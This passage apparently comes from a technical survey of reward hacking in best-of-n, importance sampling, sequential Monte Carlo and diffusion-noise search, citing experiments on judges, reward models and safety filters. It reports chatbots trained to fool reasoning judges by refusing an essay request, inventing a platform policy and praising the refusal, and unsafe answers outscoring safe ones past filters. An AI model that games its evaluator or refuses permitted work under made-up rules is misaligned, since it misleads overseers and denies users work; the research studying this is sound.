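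It fails badly when the target is split between ordinary outputs and a rare one. Chatterjee and Diaconis give an example of this kind. Suppose a generator has a million equally likely outputs, and the target puts half its probability on one of them and spreads the rest evenly. The exponential of the KL divergence is about 500, but a pool of 500 almost certainly misses the special output, and you can't tell from the pool that it exists. Beh, Flayac and colleagues (2026), in *Consistency considerations for rare-event importance sampling*, found that the exact condition is a pool much larger than the ratio of target to proposal probability that is typical for draws from the target. Half of the draws from the target have a ratio of 500,000 here, so the pool needs well over 500,000 draws.

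A pool of 1,000 samples misses the special output 99.9% of the time. All its weights are then equal, so the formula for effective sample size gives 1,000, the highest possible value. The chi-squared identity, which describes very large pools, gives 0.004. In the coin example, the identity gives 0.0004 for 1,000 samples, but the formula can never return less than 1. The effective sample size detects poor coverage only if the pool contains some of the poorly covered outputs.

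Chatterjee and Diaconis found the same weakness in a related check, which estimates the variance of the weighted average from the sample. They proved that, for any tolerance, this check will very probably pass by a sample size that does not depend on the problem. In the coin example, the estimated error stayed small from one draw to a million, although the real error did not. They suggest using the largest normalised weight instead, averaged over repeated pools. This worked on the coins, but they acknowledge that it also fails on the million-output example.

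### Proposals that move

When the base rarely produces samples that are likely under the target, drawing enough of them takes a lot of compute, and changing the proposal is usually better. Adaptive importance sampling does this in rounds.

1. Draw a pool from the current proposal, which at the start is the base.
2. Get the judge's scores and give each output the weight $\frac{P(x)}{q(x)}e^{\beta r(x)}$.
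3. Refit the proposal to the weighted pool, so that it produces highly weighted outputs more often.
4. Repeat with the new proposal.

For step 3, a standard choice is the proposal that minimises $\mathrm{KL}(Q\,\|\,q)$ within some family of simple distributions. Only the term $-\mathbb{E}_Q[\log q(x)]$ depends on $q$, and the weighted pool gives an estimate of it. Minimising this estimate means maximising $\sum_i w_i\log q(x_i)$, which is weighted maximum-likelihood fitting. For a normal distribution, the new mean is the weighted mean of the pool. In language models, the simple distribution can be over a model's internal vectors rather than over text.

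The ratio $P/q$ keeps the target fixed while the proposal moves. Suppose each output is a single number drawn from a standard normal distribution, and the judge's score equals that number. Tilting at inverse temperature β moves the mean to β and leaves the width unchanged. With β = 3, weighting by $(P/q)e^{3x}$ gives a mean of 3 after any number of rounds. Without the ratio, the weights are $e^{3x}$ alone, and each round adds another 3 to the mean. After three rounds the mean is 9, which is equivalent to a single tilt at β = 9, even though the search is still set to β = 3.

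The *cross-entropy method* replaces the tilted distribution with a simpler target, the base distribution restricted to outputs that score above a threshold. Beh and colleagues define the method as choosing the proposal with the smallest KL divergence from that restricted distribution. The maximum-likelihood step gives every output below the threshold a weight of zero, so it fits the proposal only to the top scorers. A common recipe draws 1,000 outputs, keeps the best 100, refits the proposal and repeats, with the threshold rising each round.

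When the aim is to estimate how rare high scores are, the top scorers still need the weight $P/q$. Many users only want high scores and omit this weight. Each round then selects the top tenth of the previous round's outputs, and the calculation no longer uses the base. In the normal example, refitting both mean and width without the weight moves the mean to 1.76, 2.48 and 2.77 in successive rounds, and narrows the standard deviation from 1 to 0.41, 0.17 and 0.07. The proposal's KL divergence from the base rises to 2.0, 4.4 and 6.0 nats. The effective sample size is still 100 in every round, because the 100 selected outputs have equal weight. Conditioning by adaptive sampling, a method for designing proteins and other molecules, keeps the base in its weights.

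Even when the weights are correct, it can be hard to tell from them how far a search has gone. A common precaution is to raise the inverse temperature in small steps, so that each target is close to the last. The table shows five rounds of the normal example, with the inverse temperature raised by 1 each round and the proposal then refitted perfectly. The judge in this example is flawed, because true quality equals the score only up to 2 and then falls by 1 for each further point of score.

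| Round | Average score | Average true quality | Effective sample size of the round's 1,000 outputs | Effective sample size of 1,000 base outputs for the same target | KL divergence of the refitted proposal from the base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0.83 | 368 | 368 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2 | 1.20 | 368 | 18 | 2.0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.83 | 368 | 0.12 | 4.5 |
| 4 | 4 | −0.02 | 368 | 0.0001 | 8.0 |
| 5 | 5 | −1.00 | 368 | under 0.0001 | 12.5 |

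The effective sample sizes are large-pool values, so they can be below 1. True quality peaks in round 2, returns to the base average in round 4, and falls below it in round 5. The ordinary effective sample size stays at 368 because it compares each target with the previous round's proposal, and that gap never changes. The last two columns compare the target and the refitted proposal with the base, and both change sharply.

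### Sequential Monte Carlo

Long outputs are hard to weight all at once because small preferences multiply over hundreds of steps, as in the coin example. Sequential Monte Carlo instead applies the weights as the outputs are generated.

1. Start N outputs for the same request.
2. Extend each by one step, such as a sentence, or one pass of noise removal in a diffusion model.
3. Score the unfinished outputs, and multiply each one's weight by its new score divided by its previous score.
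4. Resample: draw N outputs from the pool with probabilities proportional to their weights. Promising ones get copied, others disappear, and all weights become equal again.
5. Repeat from step 2 until the outputs are complete.

The intermediate scores must be positive, and the score of a finished output is $e^{\beta r(x)}$. Multiplying the ratios in step 3 along an output's history cancels every score except the first and last, so the procedure still targets the tilted distribution. In *Discrete Diffusion Inference-Time Control with Nested Sequential Monte Carlo*, Yadala Chanchu, Abdulsamad and Naesseth (2026) found that an algorithm in Uehara and colleagues' tutorial omits the division by the previous score. That algorithm therefore targets the wrong distribution, even with unlimited samples, and in their test the judge's scores did not rise during generation.

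Resampling eliminates some good outputs and duplicates others by chance, so many implementations don't resample at every step, but only when the effective sample size drops below a set level, often half the pool. Effective sample size works well for this purpose because it measures how unequal the weights have become, and when they are very unequal, most of the computation is spent on outputs that have little weight.

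The weak point is the intermediate score. Ideally it equals the average of $e^{\beta r}$ over all the ways the base model might finish the output. Nobody can compute that average, so practitioners either train a model to predict it or estimate it from a few sample completions. As a test, Yadala Chanchu and colleagues steered a small text diffusion model towards toxic language, averaging over either 4 or 16 quick guesses at the finished text. With four outputs in the pool, using 16 guesses instead of 4 raised the share of texts that the judge classed as toxic from 25% to 31%. The share rose from 19% to 36% according to a second classifier that wasn't used in the steering. Each figure is based on 150 texts, so the increase from 25% to 31% could easily be chance.

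Zhu and Lu (2026), in *On the Power of (Approximate) Reward Models for Inference-Time Scaling*, worked out how such inaccuracies accumulate. They assume that the score of an unfinished output differs from the average score of its next-step continuations by a factor of at most $1+\varepsilon$. In the worst case, the computation that any sampler needs for a task of $k$ steps grows at least as fast as $(1+\varepsilon)^{2k/3}$. For 100 steps, this expression is about 2 if $\varepsilon$ is 1%, but about 570 if $\varepsilon$ is 10%. If $\varepsilon$ shrinks in proportion to $1/k$, sequential Monte Carlo needs only a polynomial amount of computation. A method that follows a single output and chooses each step by its score reaches the target exactly only if the intermediate scores are perfect.

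Zhu and Lu's theorem is about reaching the base distribution reweighted by the judge's own final score. It therefore explains less than they suggest about why imperfect reward models are good enough. ε measures whether the judge's early scores agree with its later ones. A judge that consistently overrates padding, in drafts as well as in finished answers, can have an ε of zero, and sequential Monte Carlo would then produce padded answers very efficiently.

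### What the weights leave out

The formula for the effective sample size uses only the judge's scores and the probabilities under the base and the proposal. It does not include true quality, so a good judge and a bad one can give the same value, as they can for the KL divergence of best-of-n.

For example, the judge with one blind spot wrongly gives one output in 1,000 the top score, so a pool of 1,000 has a 37% chance of containing no flawed output. If it contains none, reweighting the pool to imitate best-of-100 gives an estimated quality of about 2.5. If it contains exactly one, that output gets 9.5% of the weight and the estimate is about 2.0. The effective sample size is 20 in both cases, so it can't be used to tell them apart.

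A high effective sample size can be a symptom of hacking. Suppose that 200 of 1,000 answers contain a phrase that makes the judge award 10 points, and all the others get 5. At a temperature of 0.5, the effective sample size is about 200, which looks healthy, but nearly all the weight is on answers with undeserved scores. Suppose instead that the judge correctly gives one excellent answer 10 points and the other 999 answers 5. The effective sample size is then 1.1, and selecting the excellent answer is the right decision. Concentrated weight is a reason to examine the few outputs that dominate, but it isn't evidence against them.

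Resampling can also produce a high effective sample size. Elvira and colleagues point out that the formula uses only the weights, so after resampling it returns N even if the pool consists of N copies of one output. They would like a version that accounts for how different the samples are. They also suggest multiplying each weight by the size of the property one wants to average, but this isn't possible when that property is true quality, because its values are unknown.

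Improving the proposal makes the weights more even and can coincide with overfitting to the judge. Ou and colleagues trained a proposal to reduce the variation in the weights. On small synthetic problems it achieved the highest scores but produced less diverse outputs, "likely due to reward over-optimisation". This explanation was a guess, because those tests had no separate measure of quality. Yadala Chanchu and colleagues used a second classifier as a separate measure. In one variant of their method, raising the number of continuations considered at each step from 16 to 32 barely changed the judge's toxicity rate, from 74% to 71%, but lowered the second classifier's rate from 66% to 51%. This is one comparison out of many and may not replicate. If the second classifier's drop is real, nothing computed from the weights could have revealed it, because that classifier had no influence on them.

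The effective sample size has a more useful interpretation when the divergence is measured from the base, because most of what anyone knows about a judge comes from checking it on ordinary outputs. If an auditor has compared scores with true quality on 1,000 base outputs, roughly $1{,}000/(1+\chi^2)$ of those checks still apply to the selected outputs. That number is 20 for best-of-100 and 0.12 in round 3 of the adaptive search, so the audit provides almost no evidence about what the search now produces. The judge may still be right there, since the table's last three columns would have been identical if true quality had kept rising with the score.

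A search with a moving proposal therefore needs two measurements. The effective sample size against the current proposal shows whether the latest weighted average is numerically reliable, and the KL divergence from the base shows how far the search has moved beyond the outputs on which the judge was tested. The proposal's divergence is the average of $\log\left(q(x)/P(x)\right)$ over its own samples, so computing it requires no further calls to the judge. The target's divergence is $\beta\,\mathbb{E}_Q[r]-\log Z$, which can be estimated from the weighted pool. Since $1+\chi^2$ is at least $e^{\mathrm{KL}}$, 1,000 audited outputs from the base have an effective sample size of at most about 11 for a target 4.5 nats away, however large the effective sample size of the latest round is.

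## Experiments with language models

Experiments with language models use a substitute for true quality, such as a larger model's scores, the answer key to a mathematics test, or a classifier for unsafe text. The substitute reveals the judge's errors only where it does not share them.

### A larger model as the truth

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, designed an experiment that several later studies have copied. They needed more quality labels than they could afford to collect from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a neural network) to provide the labels instead. They called it the gold model and proceeded as follows.

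1. A chatbot wrote pairs of answers to the same requests.
2. The gold model marked the answer it scored higher in each pair, which produced 100,000 comparisons.
3. Smaller reward models, with 3 million to 3 billion parameters, learned from 90,000 of these comparisons to predict the gold model's choices.
4. Each smaller model served as the judge in best-of-n, and the gold model scored the winners.

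The judges' scores kept rising with n, but the gold scores rose and then fell. Write $d$ for the square root of the KL divergence from the chatbot, and measure gold scores from the average of a single answer. The winners' gold scores then followed the curve

$$R(d)=d(\alpha-\beta d).$$

Here α is how fast quality rises at the start, and β is how strongly the judge's errors reduce it as the number of draws grows. Gao and colleagues derived the formula from runs of up to 1,000 draws. It then predicted the result of a 60,000-draw search well, which is stronger evidence for the formula than its fit to the original runs.

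The curve peaks at $d=\alpha/2\beta$ and returns to zero at twice that distance, where the KL divergence is four times as large. Since the divergence grows with the logarithm of n, getting there takes an enormous number of draws. For a judge whose curve peaks at 32 draws, the formula gives these gains:

| Draws | KL divergence (nats) | Share of the maximum gain |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 4 | 0.64 | 75% |
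| 32 | 2.50 | 100% |
| 750 | 5.62 | 75% |
| 60,000 | 10.0 | 0% |

In the earlier example, the judge with one blind spot lost its whole gain much sooner, after a little over 700 draws. The gentler curve in this experiment suggests that real reward models have many flaws of different rarity, or different flaws on different requests, though the result can't distinguish between these explanations.

Larger judges led to higher gold scores, and both α and β changed smoothly and roughly logarithmically with the judge's size. More training comparisons also helped, but Gao and colleagues found no equally clean formula for their effect. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, judges of every size did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, while training four times on the same comparisons made no difference. The size of the generator mattered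 less. A generator with 6 billion parameters gained less from selection than one with 1.2 billion, but its gold score peaked at almost the same KL divergence.

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, returned to the question of data with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and judges of 0.6 to 4 billion. Their largest training set had 300 comparisons for each of 1,000 requests. They found that the gain in gold score grows roughly as

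$$\sqrt{\min(\log M,\;K)},$$

where $M$ is the number of comparisons and $K$ is the KL divergence allowed. The formula explained 97–99% of the variation in their results. It implies that when data is the limiting factor, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 raises the gain by only about a quarter. It also implies that the useful number of draws grows roughly in proportion to the number of relevant comparisons, since the KL divergence of best-of-n is close to $\log n-1$.

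This formula levels off and never falls, so it describes the gain the data can support but leaves out the damage from searching further. In the theoretical part of the paper, Aouad and colleagues construct a judge that reaches this plateau and stays there. It compares every pair within a fixed set of answers and prefers the answer that wins most often. Limited data alone therefore doesn't force quality to fall. The fall Gao and colleagues saw presumably comes from how a neural network scores answers unlike those it learned from.

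The weakness of both experiments is that they use a gold model in place of human judgment. They measure how well a small model copies a larger one, and any error the small model inherits counts as quality. If the gold model overrates long answers and the judge learns this from its labels, a search that favours length raises both scores and looks like progress. The gold model in the 2022 experiment also gave consistent labels, whereas people often contradict themselves. The experiments are good evidence that selection can go too far, but they provide little evidence of how many draws would be too many for human readers.

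### Answers that can be checked

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty because answers can be checked against a key. In *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GSM8K, the school mathematics test on which *From Curiosity to Caution* also reported a rise and fall in accuracy. They stored 512 answers from three small chatbots to each of the 1,319 test questions. The judges were two reward models, OASST-RM-2.1 (1.4 billion parameters) and Skywork-Reward-V2 (1.7 billion).

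With the OASST judge, the winner's score rose with n for every chatbot, while accuracy peaked and then fell. The table shows the difference in accuracy between 256 draws and a single draw, in percentage points.

| Chatbot | OASST judge | Skywork judge |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | +4.23 | +23.71 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −0.51 | +15.92 |
| Qwen3.5-4B | −1.50 | +3.11 |

Of the numbers of draws tested, one was best for Qwen. Llama gained at least 0.33 points at some number of draws below the largest tested, but at the largest it was below its starting point. Gemma's gain reached at least 4.84 points and then fell to 4.23 points at 256 draws, which was still much better than no selection.

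The losses are small, since a drop of 1.5 points is about 20 of the 1,319 questions. But the same judge helped one chatbot and hurt another, so reward hacking can't be a property of the judge alone. Perhaps the OASST judge detects Gemma's cruder mistakes but misses Qwen's rarer ones. Gao and colleagues found that the choice of chatbot hardly affected where quality peaked, but they trained their judges on the chatbot's own answers, and their two chatbots came from one family.

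Calculating these curves required knowing whether every stored answer was right, but an operator usually knows this for far fewer answers, perhaps one per request. Schweisthal and colleagues therefore developed a way to estimate best-of-n accuracy from one labelled answer per question plus a pool of unlabelled ones.

There are two simple approaches. One is to train a predictor of correctness and average its predictions over the best-of-n winners in the pool, but any error in the predictor carries over to the estimate. The other is the reweighting described earlier, which makes the labelled answers imitate best-of-n. It has almost no bias but is very noisy at large n. The *doubly robust* estimator combines the two:

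$$\hat f(n)=\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big[\hat v_i(n)+\hat w_i(n)\,(y_i-\hat q_i)\Big].$$

For question $i$ of $m$, $\hat v_i(n)$ is the predicted chance that the winner of $n$ draws is right. The label $y_i$ is 1 if the labelled answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and $\hat q_i$ is the predictor's guess at $y_i$. The weight $\hat w_i(n)$ estimates how many times more likely best-of-$n$ makes that answer. If the predictor expects 90% of the winners to be right, but the weighted labelled answers are right 6 percentage points less often than it predicted, the estimate is 84%. Statisticians call such an estimator doubly robust because it is correct on average if either the weights or the predictions are correct.

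The weights need no access to the generator's probabilities, because the best-of-n weight $nu^{n-1}$ depends only on an answer's percentile, and the pool shows roughly what that is. If $L$ of the $M$ answers in the pool score below the labelled one, and none tie with it, the estimate is

$$\hat w(n)=n\binom{L}{n-1}\Big/\binom{M}{n-1}.$$

A labelled answer's weight is n times the chance that n − 1 answers drawn at random from the pool all score lower. With 511 answers in the pool and n = 256, a labelled answer that scores higher than the whole pool has a weight of 256, and each pool answer that scores higher than it roughly halves that weight. Most of the 3,973 labelled answers in the experiment therefore had almost no weight, and the effective sample size was about 25.

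At 256 draws, reweighting alone gave confidence intervals 1.7 to 5.5 times as wide as the combined estimator's. The predictor alone gave narrow 95% intervals, but from four draws upwards they never contained the true accuracy. The combined estimator's intervals were also too narrow at 256 draws, where they contained the true accuracy in only 75–90% of runs, depending on the chatbot and judge. For Qwen with the OASST judge, the combined estimator's typical error was 5.8 points, almost four times the loss an operator would want to detect.

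Schweisthal and colleagues then used the estimates to choose n. The simplest rule takes the n with the highest estimated accuracy. A more cautious rule, Safe Improvement, computes a lower confidence limit for each n's gain over a single draw, takes the n with the highest limit, and stays at one draw if no limit is above zero. They tested the rules over 100 repetitions, each with a different labelled answer per question. The table compares the case where any selection did harm with the case where it helped most.

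| Rule | Qwen with OASST: average change | Qwen with OASST: repetitions with a loss | Gemma with Skywork: average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 256 draws | −1.50 | 100% | +23.71 |
| Highest combined estimate | −0.82 | 73% | +22.91 |
| Safe Improvement, combined estimate | −0.19 | 14% | +20.57 |
| Safe Improvement, reweighting alone | 0.00 | 1% | +16.17 |

The cautious rule prevents most of the harm and keeps most of the benefit. In theory, with plenty of data, it should cause a loss in at most about 5% of repetitions, but here it did so in 14% because the intervals were too narrow. Reweighting alone was safer because its intervals were so wide that the rule rarely made a selection.

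### Judges that agree with the truth and still choose badly

Developers often check a judge by correlating its scores with trusted labels across many requests. That can be misleading, as a small example shows.

| Answer | True quality | Judge's score |
|---|---|---|
| Easy question, answer A | 9 | 8 |
| Easy question, answer B | 8 | 9 |
| Hard question, answer A | 3 | 2 |
| Hard question, answer B | 2 | 3 |

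The correlation is 0.95, but best-of-2 returns the worse answer to both questions. The judge's scores distinguish easy questions from hard ones, but this doesn't help selection because all the candidates answer the same question.

*When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (Landesberg, 2026) measured this effect on 5,000 requests from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots. Each request had four candidate answers from versions of Meta's Llama model, and GPT-5 scored them from 0 to 100. Its scores correlated with the reference labels at 0.47 overall, but at only 0.27 among answers to the same request. Best-of-4 selection achieved 21% of the improvement over random selection that perfect selection would have achieved.

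Differences between requests accounted for 74% of the variance in the judge's scores and 81% of the variance in the reference labels. Together with the two correlations, these shares imply that agreement about answers to the same request contributes only about 0.06 of the overall correlation of 0.47.

Landesberg found the same gap with five other judges on a sample of 500 requests.

| Judge | Correlation overall | Correlation within a request | Share of possible improvement |
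|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 69.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 0.59 | 0.42 | 47.7% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 0.56 | 0.47 | 43.6% |
| Gemini-2.5-flash | 0.47 | 0.27 | 23.8% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.31 | 0.23 | 18.6% |

The reference labels come from an earlier evaluation pipeline, and Landesberg acknowledges that they are only proxies for quality. A judge that resembles whatever produced the labels would look better than it is.

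Easy cases also make a judge look better. When Landesberg added a deliberately unhelpful answer to each request, GPT-5's overall correlation rose from 0.47 to 0.82, although it became no better at telling similar answers apart. Calibration, which adjusts scores to match the labels on average, also raised the overall correlation, by about 23%. It left the quality of the selected answers almost unchanged, as expected, because it preserves the order of the scores.

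Part of the problem was that GPT-5 used only about 20 different scores, so two thirds of all pairs tied. Landesberg also asked GPT-5 which of two answers was better. On 7,000 pairs, this reduced ties from 60% to 4% and raised the share of the possible improvement achieved from 21% to 61%. Both shares are inflated because some pairs included the unhelpful answer. The advantage disappeared in stricter tests that used four candidates and accounted for the cost of the comparisons. In those tests, comparing every pair did worse than scoring each answer once.

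These results are evidence of weak selection rather than reward hacking, because four draws are too few to show a decline. But they undermine a common reason for trusting a judge with a larger search, which is a high overall correlation. Even the correlation within a request describes the whole ranking, whereas the outcome of best-of-1,000 depends almost entirely on the top 1%. In a small pilot that drew all four candidates from the same generator, as best-of-n normally does, the overall correlation was 0.70, but selection captured 2.2% of the possible improvement. That 2.2% is very uncertain because the pilot had only 24 requests.

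### Filters that let unsafe answers through

Many systems reject candidate answers that a safety filter flags and return the highest-scoring one that remains. In *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*, Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) studied what happens to unsafe answers that the filter misses, and they call it *safety hacking* when the system returns one.

Drawing more candidates makes it more likely that an unsafe answer passes the filter, but it also supplies more safe answers. The outcome depends on which group reaches the highest scores. In a simulation by Wachi and colleagues, 39% of candidates are safe and pass the filter, 1% are unsafe and pass, and the filter correctly rejects the other 60%. The safe answers score 0.8 on average, with a standard deviation of 0.2. The unsafe answers that pass average 0.2, and the judge's errors on them have a standard deviation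 of 1.

With 100 draws, the best of about 39 safe candidates scores about 1.2, and there is usually about one unsafe candidate, which will probably score lower. With 1,000 draws, the best of about 390 safe candidates scores 1.4, while the best of about 10 unsafe ones scores 1.7. In the simulation, the unsafe share of returned answers rose from 2.3% with one draw to 99.96% with 8,192. Choosing at random among the answers that passed the filter kept the share near 2.3%. Wachi and colleagues prove that if the unsafe answers have a sufficiently heavier upper tail of scores, this share approaches 100% as the number of draws grows, however rarely the filter makes a mistake.

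The next experiment used real models and 714 requests designed to elicit harmful content. Qwen2.5-7B wrote 256 answers to each request, Llama Guard 3 filtered them, and a reward model called Beaver chose among the rest. A separate classifier from the HarmBench project provided the labels treated as ground truth. The share of returned answers labeled unsafe rose from 9.1% with one draw to 13.4% with 256.

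With one draw, an unsafe answer gets through only because there is no alternative. With 256 draws, the lack of a safe alternative accounted for 1.6 percentage points of the unsafe-answer rate. For the other 11.7 points, at least one safe answer had passed the filter, but Beaver scored an unsafe one higher. Beaver may reward answers that do what the user asked, and for these requests those answers are often harmful.

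When Wachi and colleagues replaced Beaver with a Skywork reward model and kept the same candidates and filter, the unsafe share at 256 draws was 6.8%, lower than with a single draw. Drawing more candidates therefore made the system less safe with Beaver but safer with Skywork, a difference that could not be predicted from the filter's error rate.

They also tried a softer selection rule that limits the chi-squared divergence from the answers that pass the filter. Compared with best-of-n, it stayed closer to the random-choice baseline with Beaver but returned more unsafe answers with Skywork (8.7% against 6.8%), because it relied less on a judge that ranked the answers well.

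The rates apply to hostile requests, not to ordinary use. HarmBench's classifier is also a model, so an unsafe answer that both it and Llama Guard miss counts as safe. The comparison between the two judges is more reliable than either rate, because both judges chose from the same answers with the same labels.

### When the second judge has the same blind spot

Having a second judge check the first one's choices is a useful precaution only if the two make different mistakes. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared chatbots acting as graders with classifiers that return only probabilities for the permitted verdicts. On criteria with graded levels, the two kinds of judge agreed with each other more than with the human labels. Passing a classifier's uncertain verdicts to a chatbot improved accuracy by at most 2.7 percentage points over the best single judge, even with ideally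 chosen uncertainty thresholds.

Optimisation can turn such shared errors into a complete failure of the evaluation. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) followed the gold-model design, with OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b as the gold judge. They trained smaller judges on its verdicts, then used reinforcement learning, which unlike best-of-n changes the generator, to train chatbots to score well with the smaller judges.

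Some judges gave a score immediately. Regardless of the judge's size, chatbots trained with these judges eventually received nearly perfect scores from their own judge but lower and lower scores from gpt-oss. Other judges wrote out their reasoning first, imitating gpt-oss. Chatbots trained with these judges also received high scores from gpt-oss, so by the usual test there was no reward hacking.

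Liu and colleagues then inspected more than 100 of the answers, all of which used the same strategy. For example, when asked for an essay on the habits of successful people, a chatbot based on Llama-3.1-8B refused, citing a platform policy against writing text. It added a marker to suggest that the answer had ended, praised its own refusal, and then made up the policy it claimed to be following. The instructions to gpt-oss already included rules against such tricks, and several attempts to strengthen them failed.

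The strategy also worked on a judge that was not used in training. On the creative-writing section of Arena-Hard, a public benchmark, GPT-4.1 preferred this chatbot's answers to Gemini 2.0 Flash's about 90% of the time. That placed the chatbot above much stronger models, including Gemini 2.5.

The usual check on the judges, their agreement with the gold judge gpt-oss on ordinary answers, did not reveal these problems. On a scale where 100 is perfect agreement, the largest judge without reasoning scored 87.8, and the small reasoning judge that led to the refusals scored 85.9. A reasoning judge of the same size trained without gpt-oss's reasoning scored 85.1, but chatbots trained with it fooled only that judge. Copying gpt-oss's reasoning may therefore have given the first small judge the same weaknesses, although that can't explain why GPT-4.1 shared them.

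Best-of-n is much less likely to produce such refusals. The chatbots' gold scores began to climb steeply only after 700 to 1,000 training steps, and an untrained chatbot would hardly ever write one. But best-of-n can exploit a flaw shared by two judges without any training if the generator already produces answers that trigger it. Padding and flattery are common in ordinary chatbot answers, and a second judge that also rewards them will approve the selected answers.

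## Experiments with image generators and robot controllers

Generated images have no correct answer to compare against, so experiments with image generators usually select images with one metric and check them with another. Simulated robots allow a stricter test because the simulator can replay a selected action and compute its actual effect.

### Searching over noise

A diffusion model is a neural network that predicts a clean picture from a noisy one. Generating a new picture takes these steps.

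1. Fill a grid with random numbers from a standard normal distribution. This is the starting noise.
2. Use the network to predict the clean picture from the grid and the user's request.
3. Move the grid a little towards the prediction, which removes some of the noise.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3, usually a few dozen times, until no noise is left.

Many samplers add no randomness beyond the starting noise, so that noise and the request fully determine the picture. A search can try different starting noises and compare the finished pictures using only the judge's score for each one.

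Ma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Scaling for Diffusion Models beyond Scaling Denoising Steps*, tested several searches of this kind. *Random search* draws n starting noises independently, generates a picture from each and keeps the one with the highest score. This is best-of-n, because independent noises give independent pictures. *Zero-order search* is local:

1. Draw one starting noise.
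2. Draw a few variations of it, all at the same small distance from it.
3. Generate a picture from each variation and get the judge's scores.
4. Take the best variation as the new starting noise, and repeat from step 2.

They also tried adding noise back to half-finished images and keeping the best continuations, much as sequential Monte Carlo does. Backpropagating the judge's gradient through all the steps used more memory and had no clear advantage over local search in their test.

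In one set of experiments, the generator had to produce pictures of a given kind of object from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. The judge was a classifier that scored each picture by how strongly it recognised the object. Beyond a certain number of candidates, the pictures' Fréchet inception distance (FID) got worse. FID compares the statistics of a large set of generated pictures with those of real ones, and lower is better. Ma and colleagues attributed this to a loss of variety. More of the generated pictures resembled real photographs, but together they covered less of the range that real photographs cover. The researchers call this *verifier hacking*, using "verifier" to mean a judge.

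This differs from reward hacking as defined earlier, because the individual pictures apparently kept improving. Even a perfect judge of single pictures would reduce variety, since always choosing the most recognisable husky leaves out the unusual ones. That matters to someone who wants varied training images, but not to someone who wants one picture.

Ma and colleagues argue that local search overfits less because it stays near a random starting point. Each of the thousands of searches starts from different noise and ends near it, so the images keep some of their variety. FID did worsen less on ImageNet. With larger steps, however, FID began to worsen again after about 1,000 runs of the network.

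Their experiments with written requests give less support to this argument. FLUX.1-dev, a diffusion model with 12 billion parameters, generated pictures for the 200 requests in a test set called DrawBench. Three judges scored the pictures. The Aesthetic Score predicts how attractive people would find a picture, regardless of the request, CLIPScore measures how well the picture matches the request, and ImageReward predicts overall human preference. A fourth option averaged each picture's rank under all three. Gemini 1.5 Flash, which was not used in the selection, then graded the winners from 0 to 100. Each search had enough computation to generate about 96 pictures per request.

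| Judge | Search | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | ImageReward | Gemini's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | 5.79 | 0.71 | 0.97 | 84.29 |
| Aesthetic Score | Random | 6.38 | 0.69 | 0.99 | 86.04 |
| Aesthetic Score | Local | 6.33 | 0.69 | 0.96 | 85.90 |
| CLIPScore | Random | 5.68 | 0.82 | 1.22 | 86.15 |
| CLIPScore | Local | 5.72 | 0.81 | 1.16 | 85.48 |
| ImageReward | Random | 5.81 | 0.74 | 1.58 | 87.09 |
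| ImageReward | Local | 5.79 | 0.73 | 1.50 | 86.22 |
| All three | Random | 6.06 | 0.77 | 1.41 | 88.18 |
| All three | Local | 5.99 | 0.77 | 1.38 | 87.25 |

Selecting for attractiveness made the pictures match their requests slightly less well, and selecting for the match made them slightly less attractive. Both losses were only about 2%, and Gemini's grade rose in every case. With CLIPScore as the judge, local search lost less attractiveness than random search did, but it also gained less CLIPScore. Gemini graded the pictures from local search lower than those from random search with every judge. Local search therefore seems to have improved the pictures less for the same number generated, rather than to have avoided harmful overfitting, because an outside grader would be expected to prefer its pictures if it had avoided overfitting.

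In *Inference-Time Scaling of Diffusion Models for Infrared Data Generation*, Horstmann, Clouser and Khezeli (2025) compared the same two searches on infrared street scenes. Their judge was a version of CLIP they had trained to tell infrared pictures from ordinary black-and-white ones. With enough computation for 12 pictures per request, random search improved FID from 74.58 to 66.74, and local search improved it to 69.15. On ImageNet, local search had done better on this kind of measure, but 12 draws may be too few for the loss of variety to show.

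The argument for staying close to the starting noise also has a theoretical problem. *MIRA* (2025) proves that the distance between two starting noises does not limit how much the resulting distributions of pictures differ, and gives examples in which a tiny change to the noise produces a very different picture. A search can therefore stay close to the starting noise and still end up with pictures that the judge scores very inaccurately.

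### Changing only the judge

*Visual Autoregressive Models Beat Diffusion Models on Inference Time Scaling* (Riise, Kaya and Papadopoulos, 2025) changed only the judge, keeping the generator and the number of draws fixed, to separate the effect of the judge from the effect of the search. The generator, Infinity-2B, builds a picture from coarse to fine in 13 stages by drawing tokens, much as a chatbot writes text, rather than by diffusion.

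The requests came from T2I-CompBench++, a benchmark that tests whether a picture contains what the user asked for, such as a green apple and a red kiwi, or a bee to the left of a key. Each judge selected the best of 195 pictures, and the benchmark's own measures then scored the selected pictures. These measures check colour, shape and texture with BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, and check positions and counts with an object detector.

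| Judge | Colour | Shape | Texture | Position | Count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (one picture) | 0.75 | 0.47 | 0.61 | 0.26 | 0.54 |
| Aesthetic Score | 0.74 | 0.47 | 0.58 | 0.23 | 0.54 |
| CLIPScore | 0.79 | 0.54 | 0.70 | 0.26 | 0.58 |
| ImageReward | 0.84 | 0.62 | 0.74 | 0.27 | 0.61 |
| Average rank of these three | 0.81 | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.29 | 0.61 |
| LLaVA-OneVision | 0.82 | 0.60 | 0.72 | 0.36 | 0.62 |

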